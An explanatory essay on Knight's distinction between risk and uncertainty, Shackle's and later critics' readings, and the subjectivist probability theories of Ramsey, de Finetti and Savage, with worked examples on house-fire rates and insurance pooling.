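# Risk and Knightian uncertainty: Knight, Shackle and Gigerenzer on whether probabilities can describe an unpredictable future

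## What it means to give the future a probability

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about the future that nobody can express as a measured probability. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight (1885–1972), whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) tries to explain why some businesses earn profits that competition does not eliminate. Knight used "risk" for situations where someone knows, by calculation or from records, what share of similar cases ends in each outcome. He used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody knows this, usually because the case is too unlike others to group with them.

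The British economist G. L. S. Shackle (1903–1992) went further. According to Stephen's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1986), he used a series of books, beginning in 1949, to reject the probability-based approach to business decisions and outline his own model. Gerd Gigerenzer (born 1947), a German psychologist who studies how people decide, argues that simple rules often work better than probability models when the future is unstable. Others disagree with all of them and hold that a rational person can always give a probability. Still others would keep probability but give a set of numbers where a single number would be too precise.

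### A house and a factory

What is the chance that a given house in England burns this year, or that a new kind of factory makes a profit?

The first question seems to have a straightforward answer. Fire services in England attended 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026, according to MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), an annual release from the housing ministry. England had 25.8 million dwellings at the start of that year, according to *Dwelling stock estimates, England* (2026). That is about 1 fire per 1,000 dwellings.

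The answer depends on what "burns" means. 29% of those fires left no fire damage, and only 14% spread beyond the room where they started. The chance of some fire damage is therefore nearer 1 in 1,400, and the chance of a fire that spreads beyond the room is about 1 in 7,000. Once we fix the meaning, we can find the answer by counting, at least for dwellings in general. MHCLG recorded 25,465 dwelling fires the year before and 31,385 ten years earlier, so last year's rate is a decent guide to this year's. Knight also used the example of a burning building, and thought it would be ridiculous to work out such a figure from first principles instead of tabulating fires.

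It is harder to give a probability to the success of a new factory. In *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit*, Shackle (1970) describes a firm considering a plant built around a new technique or product. The plant would cost an appreciable part of everything the firm has, and the firm can build one like it perhaps once in twenty years. Shackle asks where anyone could find a record of even a few roughly similar cases from which to work out the chance of success.

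Knight gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. Factory extensions are not rare, so one could in principle count how many succeeded. Knight granted that the resulting figure might not be entirely meaningless, but he found it hard to imagine anyone basing a decision on it, because the manufacturer would give far more weight to his own judgment of his case.

### Three readings of "probability"

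Part of the trouble is that people may mean different things by "the probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes many readings of the word, three of which matter most in this debate.

The oldest interpretation defines probability by equally likely cases. The mathematicians Abraham de Moivre and Pierre-Simon Laplace made it standard in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all cases. A fair die has six faces, three of them even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. This works for games of chance because the makers of dice and cards take care that no case has an advantage over another. Houses have no such equally likely cases. For the factory, the answer depends on how one chooses to divide the cases. If they are "pays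 off" and "does not pay off", the probability of success is 1/2. If one splits the second case into "loses a little" and "ruins the firm" and treats all three as equally likely, the probability drops to 1/3, though nobody has learned anything new about the factory.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of cases in a group in which the event happens. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for house fires is an example. The group is called the *reference class*, and choosing it is a well-known problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. A house may likewise belong to the classes of thatched cottages, homes with smokers in them and homes in Kent, and there is no reason to expect the same fire rate in each.

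In the extreme case, the reference class has only one member. A coin tossed only once lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair it is. Similarly, the first plant of its kind has no frequency of success before the firm builds it, and a frequency of 0 or 1 afterwards. Richard von Mises, one of the main developers of the frequency theory, accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person.

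The third reading takes probability to be a person's degree of belief, called a *subjective probability*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring it by betting prices. If £0.30 is the price at which a woman is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.3. The best-known argument that such numbers ought to obey the rules of probability is also based on betting. This reading applies easily to single cases. A director of the firm can be 60% confident in the new plant even if there has never been one like it, and the definition doesn't make her wrong if another director is only 20% confident, or make him wrong either.

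So someone who interprets probability as frequency and someone who interprets it as belief can agree on every fact about the factory and still disagree about whether it has a probability.

### Adding and averaging

For a finite list of outcomes, all three readings share the same arithmetic. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reduced it to a few axioms in 1933. No probability is below 0. The complete set of outcomes has probability 1. And if two outcomes A and B cannot both happen, then

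P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last rule is *additivity*. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes will occur is the sum of their probabilities. Together with the second rule, this means that the probabilities on a complete list of such outcomes sum to exactly 1, so raising one requires lowering others by the same total.

Once every outcome has a probability and a payoff, one can calculate the *expected value* by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. The fire figures can serve as an example, with invented losses of £5,000 for a fire that stays in one room and £100,000 for one that spreads.

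| What happens in the year | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire, or no fire damage | 0.99929 | £0 | £0.00 |
| Damage within one room | 0.00057 | £5,000 | £2.85 |
| Fire spreads further | 0.00014 | £100,000 | £14.00 |
| Total | 1.00000 | | £16.85 |

The expected loss is £16.85 a year. Additivity also gives the chance of any fire damage, 0.00057 + 0.00014 = 0.00071, or about 1 in 1,400 as before.

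The expected fire loss of £16.85 a year is an average across households, most of which lose nothing while a few lose thousands. It is most useful to someone covering many homes. An insurer with 100,000 such homes would expect to pay out about £1.7 million a year and could budget for it much as it budgets for rent. The average is less helpful to an individual owner. Shackle points out that long odds against a disaster are little comfort to someone it would ruin, which is why people will pay a premium above the expected loss to be rid of the risk.

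### Not knowing the numbers, and not knowing the list

The arithmetic in the table required a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each, as well as the losses. Kolmogorov's axioms do not supply the list or the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they fix the value 1 for the whole set of outcomes and 0 for the empty set, and leave the other starting values open. Knight stated the same two requirements in business terms. A trader who cannot foresee how any single venture will turn out can still convert his losses into a fixed cost if he knows all the possible outcomes and can accurately determine the probability of each. Either condition can fail, and the two failures are rather different.

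Knight imagines two men in front of an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, while the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first man knows every possible outcome but not the probabilities, a condition later writers call *ambiguity*. He can often resolve it by looking into the urn and estimating the proportions, or by drawing a few dozen balls and counting the colors. If he has to bet before he can do either, Knight concedes that he will have to act as though the chances were equal.

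If the urn may also hold things that nobody has thought of, a long run of red and black balls would be some evidence that it holds little else, but the man could not learn from it what else there might be, or what would happen if he drew it. The builders of the new factory are closer to this position. They can list weak demand, expensive materials and a rival who copies the process. Shackle asks what ground a decision-maker could ever have for assuming that he will have no more new ideas about what might happen. If he may have more, then probabilities that add up to 1 over his present list leave nothing for them. He can reserve some probability for "anything else", which Shackle calls the *residual hypothesis*, but he cannot describe what it contains.

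A firm can complete any list of outcomes by describing them coarsely. "The factory pays off" and "the factory does not pay off" cover everything that can happen, and a probability for one fixes the probability for the other. The firm can therefore state a probability of success even if it cannot imagine every outcome. But to compute an expected value, it must also attach a payoff to "does not pay off", which covers a disappointing year, a bankruptcy and whatever else nobody foresaw. The firm cannot estimate that payoff with much confidence because it depends partly on outcomes the firm has not imagined.

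### Stating a number, having grounds for it, and gaining by it

"Can one give a probability to an event like this?" runs together three questions that call for different sorts of evidence.

One question is whether people can state a probability for a future event at all, and Knight insisted that they nearly always can. A businessman estimates how a project will turn out, and he is likely to form a second estimate of how far he can trust the first. The second estimate has the form of a probability, a proper fraction. People can produce such fractions even for unprecedented events when asked.

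A probability is warranted if something other than the say-so of the person who gave it makes it a better figure than the alternatives. The symmetry of a die warrants 1/6, and a table of fires warrants 1 in 1,000. A figure of 60% for the factory needs some such support to be better than 20%, and obeying the rules of probability does not provide it by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately absurd example in which a person is 99.9% sure that one particular sentence rules the universe. He breaks no rule as long as his other probabilities are consistent with that one.

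The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a founder of the degree-of-belief reading, saw that something more was needed and looked for it in frequencies. He said that a man's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should roughly match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. This is the idea behind *calibration*, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. When people are well calibrated, events to which they give 70% occur about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many cases, and a single factory provides only one, so one would have to pool something else. Knight noticed that people already pool a man's past judgments, trusting his forecast according to how well those judgments turned out in all sorts of situations.

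The remaining question is whether acting on the number gives better results than deciding without it. The answer depends on the alternative. The firm might refuse any project whose failure would sink it, copy a successful competitor, or keep a large reserve of cash and not calculate at all. Even a probability backed by excellent evidence can make no difference to a decision. For example, a householder who would buy insurance at 1 in 1,000 and also at 1 in 7,000 gains nothing from learning which is right. A number with little evidence behind it can still be useful if it makes the directors compare projects they would otherwise have chosen by mood, but it can do harm if they borrow as much as the firm could repay in a worst case that somebody made up. Only a record of how decisions turned out, with and without the numbers, can show which of these effects is common. Gigerenzer's objection to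 probability models is mostly about whether they improve decisions.

Someone can answer "yes" to one of the three questions and "no" to the next. Knight did not doubt that businessmen put figures on their judgments, but he held that it was "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgment is correct. Yet he also allowed that a person may properly act on a probability based only on ignorance if they can get nothing better.

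## Knight: measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

Knight came to probability by trying to explain business profit. His book began as a doctoral thesis, "A Theory of Business Profit", which he defended in 1916, according to *The Writing and Reception of Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (Emmett, 2020). In the economic theory of perfect competition, nobody should make a profit, yet real businesses make profits and losses. Suppose a chair sells for £100 and costs £90 to make, including fair pay for the owner's own work and capital. In the theory, other people will start making chairs, bidding up the price of wood and labour and undercutting each other until the £10 profit is gone.

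### Why some profit survives competition

Knight's answer starts from the fact that an entrepreneur hires workers and buys materials at agreed prices before selling the product. How much he will pay for them depends on the price he expects to get for the product. If conditions change in the meantime, the selling price can differ from the cost.

Some economists concluded that change causes profit. Knight thought they had confused change in general with unforeseen change. If every change followed known laws, everyone would foresee it and bid accordingly, and costs would again equal prices. Only changes that people fail to foresee leave a gap between the two.

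Knight also rejected the view that profit is a reward for bearing risk, as Gerrard explains in *The Road Less Travelled* (2022). He used an example from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, and no producer can tell which ones will. But if about 5% burst every year (an invented figure), a producer who wants 95 bottles to sell fills 100, and the five that burst are a cost like corks or labour. His competitors have the same cost, so the price of champagne covers it and nobody profits from it. Knight adds that it hardly matters whether the proportion is large or small, as long as producers know it.

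The same goes for whole ventures. A type of venture might bring in £120 half the time and £80 the other half. If everyone knows these odds and can undertake many such ventures, competing firms will bid the price of the labour and materials up to £100. Each venture then gains or loses £20, but a firm with hundreds of them roughly breaks even. If instead nobody knows the odds and most employers guess that the average is £90, they bid £90, and that becomes the going rate. An employer who believes the average is £100 pays only the going rate and, if he is right, keeps an average of £10 per venture.

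He earns the £10 because other people guessed too low. Knight describes profit as a "margin of error in calculation" by everyone who could have made the successful entrepreneur pay more but did not. The workers and suppliers get what their contracts promise, and the entrepreneur gets whatever remains, which may be a loss. Knight expected entrepreneurs as a class to lose money in a population that combined low ability with high "courage".

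In Knight's theory, uncertainty makes profit possible but does not guarantee it, which makes the theory hard to test. In the chapter *Frank Knight*, from a book on uncertainty and enterprise, Amar Bhidé points out that neither uncertainty nor "true profit" can be measured as Knight defines them, so no data could confirm or refute the connection. Bhidé adds that "no uncertainty, no profit" does not imply that more uncertainty brings more profit. Finding high profits in a stable trade and low profits in a chaotic one would therefore not prove Knight wrong.

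### Three kinds of probability

To explain which hazards turn into costs, Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them.

Knight calls a probability *a priori* if someone can calculate it from general principles, as with a perfect die. He says it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of a six, and that an odd result would not change our minds about the die. Each throw is exactly like every other except for factors that are really indeterminate. Knight thought businesses practically never meet this kind of probability.

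*Statistical* probability comes from counting, and fires in buildings are the standard example. Unlike throws of a die, the buildings in a fire table differ from one another. Some are brick, some are wood, and some stand next to a bakery. Insurers deal with this by dividing the buildings into narrower classes and by adjusting the rate for a particular building that seems unusually safe or dangerous. Knight saw no sharp line between the two practices.

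Knight noticed that probability would be useless for a class whose members were alike in every respect. If a group of men were exactly alike and in identical circumstances, either all or none of them would die in any given period. A death rate of 2% requires differences among the men that nobody can sort them by. Knight therefore wanted classes whose members differ only in indeterminate factors, but he admitted that no actuary ever achieves this. He wrote that we feel sure the chance of rolling a six is "really" 1/6, but that no one would confidently assign a definite "real" chance to one building's burning on one day.

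The remaining kind is the *estimate*, where, in Knight's words, "there is no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". A manufacturer thinking of enlarging his works takes account of whatever he can measure, such as the price of machines. But his final view of how the extension will turn out is a judgment, because too few other cases resemble it closely enough for him to learn much from a table of their results.

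Knight said little about how people form such judgments, and suspected that there was little to say. He compared the process to trying to remember a name. He thought we do a lot of irrelevant mental rambling and then find that we have made up our minds.

Knight distinguishes estimates from the other two kinds of probability by whether anyone can group the case with sufficiently similar cases and find out how outcomes are distributed in that group. He calls a situation a risk if this is possible and an uncertainty if it isn't. The distinction doesn't depend on how likely or how terrible the outcome is. A one-in-a-million accident is a risk if the records are good enough, and an outcome judged as likely as not can still be an uncertainty.

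### What pooling does to a risk

A known distribution is valuable because it allows people to pool cases. Suppose that each house in some country has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a given year, that a fire costs £100,000, and that the fires are independent, meaning that a fire in one house makes a fire in another no more likely. If an insurer covers *n* houses and the chance of fire is *p*, then

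expected number of fires = *np*

standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

The standard deviation measures how far the yearly total typically is from its average. For large pools, the total is within two standard deviations of the average in about 95% of years.

| Houses in the pool | Expected fires | Standard deviation | Expected loss per house | Standard deviation of loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
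| 1 | 0.002 | 0.045 | £200 | £4,468 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.5 | £200 | £45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 45 | £200 | £4.47 |

The insurer will usually see between 11 and 29 fires among 10,000 houses, and between about 1,910 and 2,090 among a million. The larger pool has a hundred times as many houses but only ten times the standard deviation, so the uncertainty per house is a tenth as large. An owner who had faced a small chance of losing £100,000 can instead pay a premium a little above £200, which is a fixed cost like the burst bottles.

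This holds only if the houses burn independently, and Knight remarked that fires tend to spread. If the 10,000 houses stood in terraces of ten that always burned together, and each terrace had a 1 in 500 chance of burning, the expected number of burnt houses would still be 20, but the standard deviation would rise from 4.5 to about 14.

It also depends on the figure of 1 in 500. If the true chance is 1 in 400, the insurer with a million houses should expect 2,500 fires and will be about £50 million short. That is £50 per house, and it would be £50 per house with ten thousand houses too. A bigger pool cancels out more of the luck and does nothing about an error in the rate. (It does make the error easier to notice: 500 extra fires in a million houses is far too many to blame on luck, while five extra in ten thousand is not.)

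Knight thought that a businessman's judgments also reflect both a fairly stable level of ability and luck that varies from one decision to the next. A long record lets an insurer separate the rate from the luck for houses, but Knight says we have no means of separating and measuring ability and luck in judgments, except within narrow limits.

### Which hazards people can insure

Knight says that an insurer must be able to predict its total losses and also argue plausibly that each customer's premium is in line with his own chance of loss. This requires classifying risks fairly accurately, and Knight ranked the branches of insurance by how well they did so.

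Life insurance came closest to measurable risk. An insurer that used a medical examination and knew a person's age, sex, occupation, home and habits could select people whose chances of dying were almost as measurable as the odds on a die. Fire insurance was less exact, because insurers had defined thousands of classes of building but still relied on judgment within them. Their policies also usually left out losses from interrupted business. Sickness and accident insurance was the furthest from measurable risk. Knight thought objective classification was impossible there, and said it was notorious that such policies cost far more than they should.

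The unusual policies sold by underwriters at Lloyd's of London were at the far end. They insured businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or against bad weather in a place with no weather records. Knight called the pricing of such policies "almost pure guesswork", yet he reported that the premiums covered the losses if the guesses were competent and cautious. The ventures had nothing in common except that a competent person had judged each one, but that turned out to be a fairly good basis for grouping them.

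More recent evidence also suggests that insurers will cover poorly understood hazards at a price. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a draft paper on the mathematician's attitude to Knight's distinction, reports that actuaries in field surveys started from the expected loss and raised the premium if the probabilities were ambiguous. It also notes that insurers are reluctant to cover new hazards with no record of frequencies.

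Lloyd's can insure a coronation, so Knight saw that uniqueness alone could not explain why a manufacturer can't insure the extension of his factory. He gave two other reasons. First, a man's judgments tend towards a regular rate of success in the long run, but we learn the rate only afterwards, and a career is too short for it to be much use in prediction. Second, the result depends largely on factors within the manufacturer himself, which an insurer can neither describe nor control. If he were insured against failure, he could choose a reckless plan or work less hard on a sound one. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take less care to avoid a loss when they are protected against it.

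### Other ways to meet uncertainty

An insurance company cannot pool the manufacturer's decisions, but the manufacturer can partly pool them himself. Knight observed that if a businessman borrows money and makes more decisions, his good guesses are more likely to offset his bad ones. He thought this was one important reason firms had grown so large. He also described promoters who did nothing but found companies and sell them. They expected some of their ventures to fail and most of the rest to disappoint, and counted on a few conspicuous successes.

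Knight called this method *consolidation*. It helps explain why shops stock goods before anyone orders them. A man may have little idea what shoes he will want next year, but a shoemaker with thousands of customers can predict their combined wants more easily than any of them can predict his own.

His other main method was *specialization*, handing the uncertainty to people better placed to deal with it. A flour miller who fears a fall in the price of wheat can pass the risk of loss to a professional speculator through a hedging contract. The speculator makes hundreds of trades for each one the miller makes, so his errors have more chance to cancel out, and he probably also knows more about wheat. Knight noted that specialization, unlike insuring a house against fire, can also make a loss less likely, because the specialist who takes over a decision may have better judgment than the person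 who would otherwise have made it.

Knight recognised, however, that someone who makes ten times as many decisions may make each one less well, so the average decision in the larger pool can be worse.

Knight thought specialization also produces the firm. In his account, people who are confident in their judgment and willing to back it guarantee fixed wages to more cautious people, who in return accept their direction and give up any claim to the results. He thought the guarantee and the control had to go together, because hardly anyone would guarantee another person's income without the power to direct that person's work.

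Knight listed four more methods of dealing with uncertainty, none of which requires knowing a probability. People can increase their control over the future. They can also get better at predicting it, and Knight pointed to trade journals, government crop statistics and paid consultants as signs that prediction had become an industry. They can avoid the most uncertain lines of business. Finally, they can spread a loss among many people, since it is better for a hundred people to lose $1,000 each than for one person to lose $100,000.

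### Passages that do not fit the textbook version

Textbooks usually simplify Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, Knight's former student, wrote in 1962 that Knight's uncertainty refers to events for which "it was not possible to specify numerical probabilities". Friedman then rejected the distinction, following the statistician Leonard Savage. Bhidé quotes the passage and finds Friedman's reading of Knight understandable, but several passages in Knight's book conflict with it.

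Knight is unclear about whether estimates differ from statistical probabilities in kind or only in degree. He insists that they are fundamentally different, but a few lines later says that the divergence is "a matter of degree only". He writes that there are all gradations between a homogeneous group of fire hazards and a unique exercise of judgment, and that we never reach either extreme. Even calling an event possible means that "such things" have happened before, which already puts it in a class. Yet at the end of the same chapter he says that no sufficiently homogeneous groups can be formed "in any way" for business decisions. The statements are compatible if he meant that similarity comes in degrees and that business decisions have too little of it to form useful groups, but he never says how much is enough.

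In another passage, Knight's businessman puts a probability on his own estimate. He therefore has a numerical probability even under uncertainty, though it lacks the objective standing of one taken from a fire insurance table.

Knight says that when only one instance is at issue, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct. In his view, a man who can bet once on drawing a red ball, knowing that 60% of the balls are red, will feel the same way about that bet as about backing a single project he judges 60% likely to succeed. The known odds would give him an advantage only if he could bet repeatedly or join with other people who were betting.

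Knight qualified this in two ways. First, he thought few cases are really isolated, because someone who makes fifty different bets at known odds can rely on the average just as well as someone who makes the same bet fifty times. He made an exception for a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake, and Shackle's firm with its once-in-twenty-years plant comes close to this. Second, he thought a person's own judgments form a rough group, so even their unmeasurable uncertainties partly offset each other over time.

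Knight's distinction is therefore mainly about what insurers, firms and markets can do with many cases. It gives little help to a person who must decide once, alone, so it is much less of a rule for individual reasoning than people often suppose.

Knight says little in these chapters about events that nobody has imagined. He comes closest when he lists the ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, such as foresight and self-confidence. There he adds "for completeness" some events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment, but he gives them only one sentence. In the next chapter, he leaves natural catastrophes, epidemics and wars out of his model of enterprise and keeps the "usual" uncertainties of weather, ordinary life and human choice, which are enough to generate profit.

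### What did Knight mean by "uncertainty"?

Knight's text contains so many qualifications that economists have disagreed about which part of it is the real theory. Bhidé quotes two of them, Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, complaining about "the overripe fruit of Knight's prose".

In an influential reading, *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, LeRoy and Singell (1987) argue that Knight never meant to deny that people have subjective probabilities. They say he shared the modern view that people always act as if they have them, and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations where insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection. Adverse selection occurs when the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy insurance, which raises the premium and drives away everyone else. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, likewise finds a well-developed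 account of the firm in Knight's remarks on moral hazard, alongside the better-known one based on uncertainty.

The passages about the businessman's estimate and the single case support LeRoy and Singell against the textbook, but their "always" is a little strong. Knight wrote that "the greater part" of decisions rest on opinions that we could turn into an opinion of a probability if we examined them, and that most people may never do so. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* also argues that Knight's estimates need not be subjective probabilities, and Knight does not say that they obey the rules of addition.

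The claim about insurance fits Knight's text less well. Knight says that the typical business risk is uninsurable "because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable", so he treats the failure of insurance as a result of uncertainty, not as its definition. His examples don't fit the claim either. Fire insurance suffers from moral hazard, yet it is his usual illustration of a measurable hazard, and the Lloyd's underwriter insures the coronation even though he is guessing. Knight does use moral hazard to explain why an outside company cannot pool a businessman's judgments, although the businessman can partly pool them himself.

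Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, make a similar criticism but propose a different reading. They say the problem begins before anyone assigns a probability, when people do not know how to classify what might happen. They contrast this with the used-car market, a standard example of adverse selection. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer does not, but both know that lemons exist and agree on what one is. In Knight's world, they argue, people may lack the categories themselves, so a businessman has to work out what the possible outcomes are before he can ask how probable they are. This would also explain why firms exist, because two people cannot write a contract about contingencies that neither can describe, and so someone has to own the business and decide what to do when they arise.

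By "classifying instances", Knight seems to mean grouping similar cases, such as fires, deaths or factory extensions. Langlois and Cosgel take him to mean listing the possible outcomes. Their reading is attractive, and Knight did say that a trader needs to know all the possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. But his manufacturer can easily list success, partial success and failure, and has difficulty because there are too few similar extensions to count. Langlois and Cosgel also suggest that the businessman's first estimate may be a qualitative survey of what could happen, with probability entering only at the second. Knight allows that the first may be a probability too, since a man may estimate the chance that his estimate of a chance is correct. The idea that people lack a list of outcomes fits Knight's sentence on revolutionary events better than it fits his main definition.

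Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, finds "an elementary confusion" in Knight's classification. Knight defines a priori probability by the perfect similarity of the cases. Runde's counterexample, as Gerrard reports it, is a weighted die. Its throws are as alike as those of a fair die, but its faces are not equally likely, and we can learn their probabilities only by throwing it many times. An a priori probability therefore requires mutually exclusive and equally probable outcomes as well as similar cases.

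Runde concludes that Knight cannot place all three kinds of probability on one scale running from very similar cases to unique ones. As *Risk versus Uncertainty in Frank Knight's Thought* (2014) summarizes the argument, we know the chances of a fair die before any throw but know frequencies only afterwards, and making cases more similar does not turn one kind of knowledge into the other.

The weighted die does refute the definition as Knight wrote it, although elsewhere in the chapter he states the missing condition, that the elementary probabilities in any such problem must be equal, and even mentions a loaded die. The damage to his theory of profit is small. His "all gradations" run from fire or life hazards to unique judgments and do not include the die. Runde's objection therefore does not affect this range, which is the one that matters for business because, by Knight's account, a priori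 probabilities hardly ever occur there.

Another possibility is that Knight used "uncertainty" in two senses. In a passage that Gerrard quotes from the opening of the book, Knight writes that once people can measure an uncertainty, it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". This is the sense tied to grouping and insurance. But when Knight discusses how people act, he says that what counts is the uncertainty they feel, whether their confidence rests on an objective probability or on faith in their own foresight. In this second sense, someone can be uncertain about a perfectly measured risk but not about a new factory whose prospects can't be measured.

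In Knight's theory, profit lasts only if entrepreneurs have different expectations and lack good statistics on similar ventures. An entrepreneur's offers for labour and materials depend on how confident he feels, so entrepreneurs with different expectations will want to make different offers. But if they could all consult good statistics, their expectations would converge on the same average and competition would eliminate the profit.

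## The case that a probability can always be given

Knight let his businessmen put figures on their judgments, but he did not give those figures the same status as a fire rate calculated from records. Subjectivists reply that every probability is someone's degree of belief, whether it concerns a house or a factory, and that a table of past fires is simply very good evidence for holding one belief over another. A person can therefore give a probability to the success of a factory that nobody has built yet.

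Frank Ramsey proposed the theory in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the same decade, according to *On rereading Savage* (2021). In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), de Finetti thought nobody would deny that people guide their actions by the probability of their conjectures. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its fullest form in 1954, and Milton Friedman used it to dismiss Knight's distinction. The economist John Kay, who thinks Friedman was wrong, quotes him as saying that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

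### Prices that guarantee a loss

Suppose a man's betting price, in de Finetti's sense, is £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and £0.50 for one that pays £1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells him both for £1.10. Exactly one will pay, so the man gets £1 back and loses £0.10 whatever the weather. If his prices were £0.50 and £0.40, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for £0.90 and collect £1. The man avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add to £1.

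A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss is called a *Dutch book*. A similar Dutch book yields the general rule of additivity. Suppose the man prices a ticket on Labour winning the next election at £0.30, one on the Conservatives at £0.20, and one on "either of those two" at £0.60. The bookmaker sells him the combined ticket for £0.60 and buys the two separate ones from him for a total of £0.50. The man loses £0.10 whatever happens, because if either party wins he collects £1 on the combined ticket and pays out £1 on one of the others, and if neither wins no ticket pays.

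The argument tests only whether a person's prices are consistent with each other, not whether they are sensible. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected *utility*. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and it need not rise in proportion to money.

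The argument also assumes that the man has one price at which he will either buy or sell. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, objected that it works only if the stakes are tiny or the man values every extra pound equally. He wanted a foundation that did not depend on money.

### What Savage's theorem assumes

Savage began with choices. In his example, a man has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The condition of the egg is the *state of the world*. A six-egg omelet and five ruined eggs are *consequences*. An *act* is anything that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl, for example, gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and five ruined eggs if it is rotten.

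Savage then laid down seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts. The first requires *completeness*, which means that given any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It also rules out circular preferences. Savage wrote that when he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and had no trouble reversing one of the preferences. That is a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it doesn't show that every pair of acts is comparable. He admitted that it was tempting to allow for incomparable acts, since people do feel undecided, and offered only a conjecture that the idea would prove "a blind alley".

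Savage's best-known postulate comes from the *sure-thing principle*, which he illustrated with a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. More generally, if two acts have the same consequence whenever some event fails to happen, that shared consequence should not affect the choice between them. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily, though Daniel Ellsberg later devised choices between urns in which many people violate it.

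The other postulates are less contentious. The person likes a consequence equally whichever state she gets it in, and her choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. She prefers some consequences to others. She can divide the world into events as improbable as she likes, for instance by including the results of a long run of coin tosses. The last postulate is a technical extension of the sure-thing principle.

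Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities for events, and a utility for each consequence, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. The probabilities and utilities are derived from her preferences, so the theorem does not assume that she has any probabilities in mind or calculates anything.

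A bet can reveal a person's probabilities. Savage imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, and offers him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, then to him it is more likely to be good. To get a number for the factory, we can offer a director a prize and let her bet either on the factory's success or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she chooses the factory when 59 balls are red but the urn when 61 are, her probability that the factory will succeed is about 0.60. The test doesn't require a second factory. Savage counted this as an advantage over the frequency view, under which it makes no sense to say that France is very unlikely to become a monarchy in the next ten years.

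Savage valued his postulates mainly as a way to "police" his own decisions for inconsistency, and thought they made a crude theory of how people behave. Friedman's "as if" concerns what economists can assume when they describe other people. If most people in an experiment violate the sure-thing principle, that is therefore direct evidence against Friedman, but Savage could answer that most people also make mistakes in logic.

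Savage acknowledged that real opinions are vague. His postulates imply that he can determine his probability of a Democratic president to any number of decimal places, and he said that he could not. A second layer of probabilities, like the Knightian businessman's estimate of how far to trust his estimate, does not express this vagueness, because the two layers average out to a single probability. Savage credits this argument to the statistician Max Woodbury. If a director thinks it equally likely that the factory's chance of success is 0.4 or 0.8, then her probability of success is the average, 0.6, and she should bet accordingly.

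### How evidence brings opinions together

The director's doubt about the chance doesn't affect her first bet, but it does affect how much she learns from the result. De Finetti explained this kind of learning with a concept now called *exchangeability*. A person regards a series of cases as exchangeable if the probability she gives any sequence of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. She gives success, success, failure the same probability as failure, success, success. She need not think the cases are independent, and one success may well make her more confident of the next. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey*, dates the concept to 1928–1930 and credits it with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief.

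De Finetti proved that someone who regards an endless series as exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown success rate *p* and spreads her belief over its possible values. Her probability for a particular sequence with *k* successes in *n* cases is

P = ∫₀¹ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*M*(*p*),

where *M* describes how she spreads her belief. A subjectivist can therefore talk about a coin's unknown chance of heads without supposing that the coin has any such property. Savage gives the example of a statistician who is sure that the chance is at most one half. This means that, for every *n*, the statistician's probability of *n* heads in a row is at most 1/2ⁿ.

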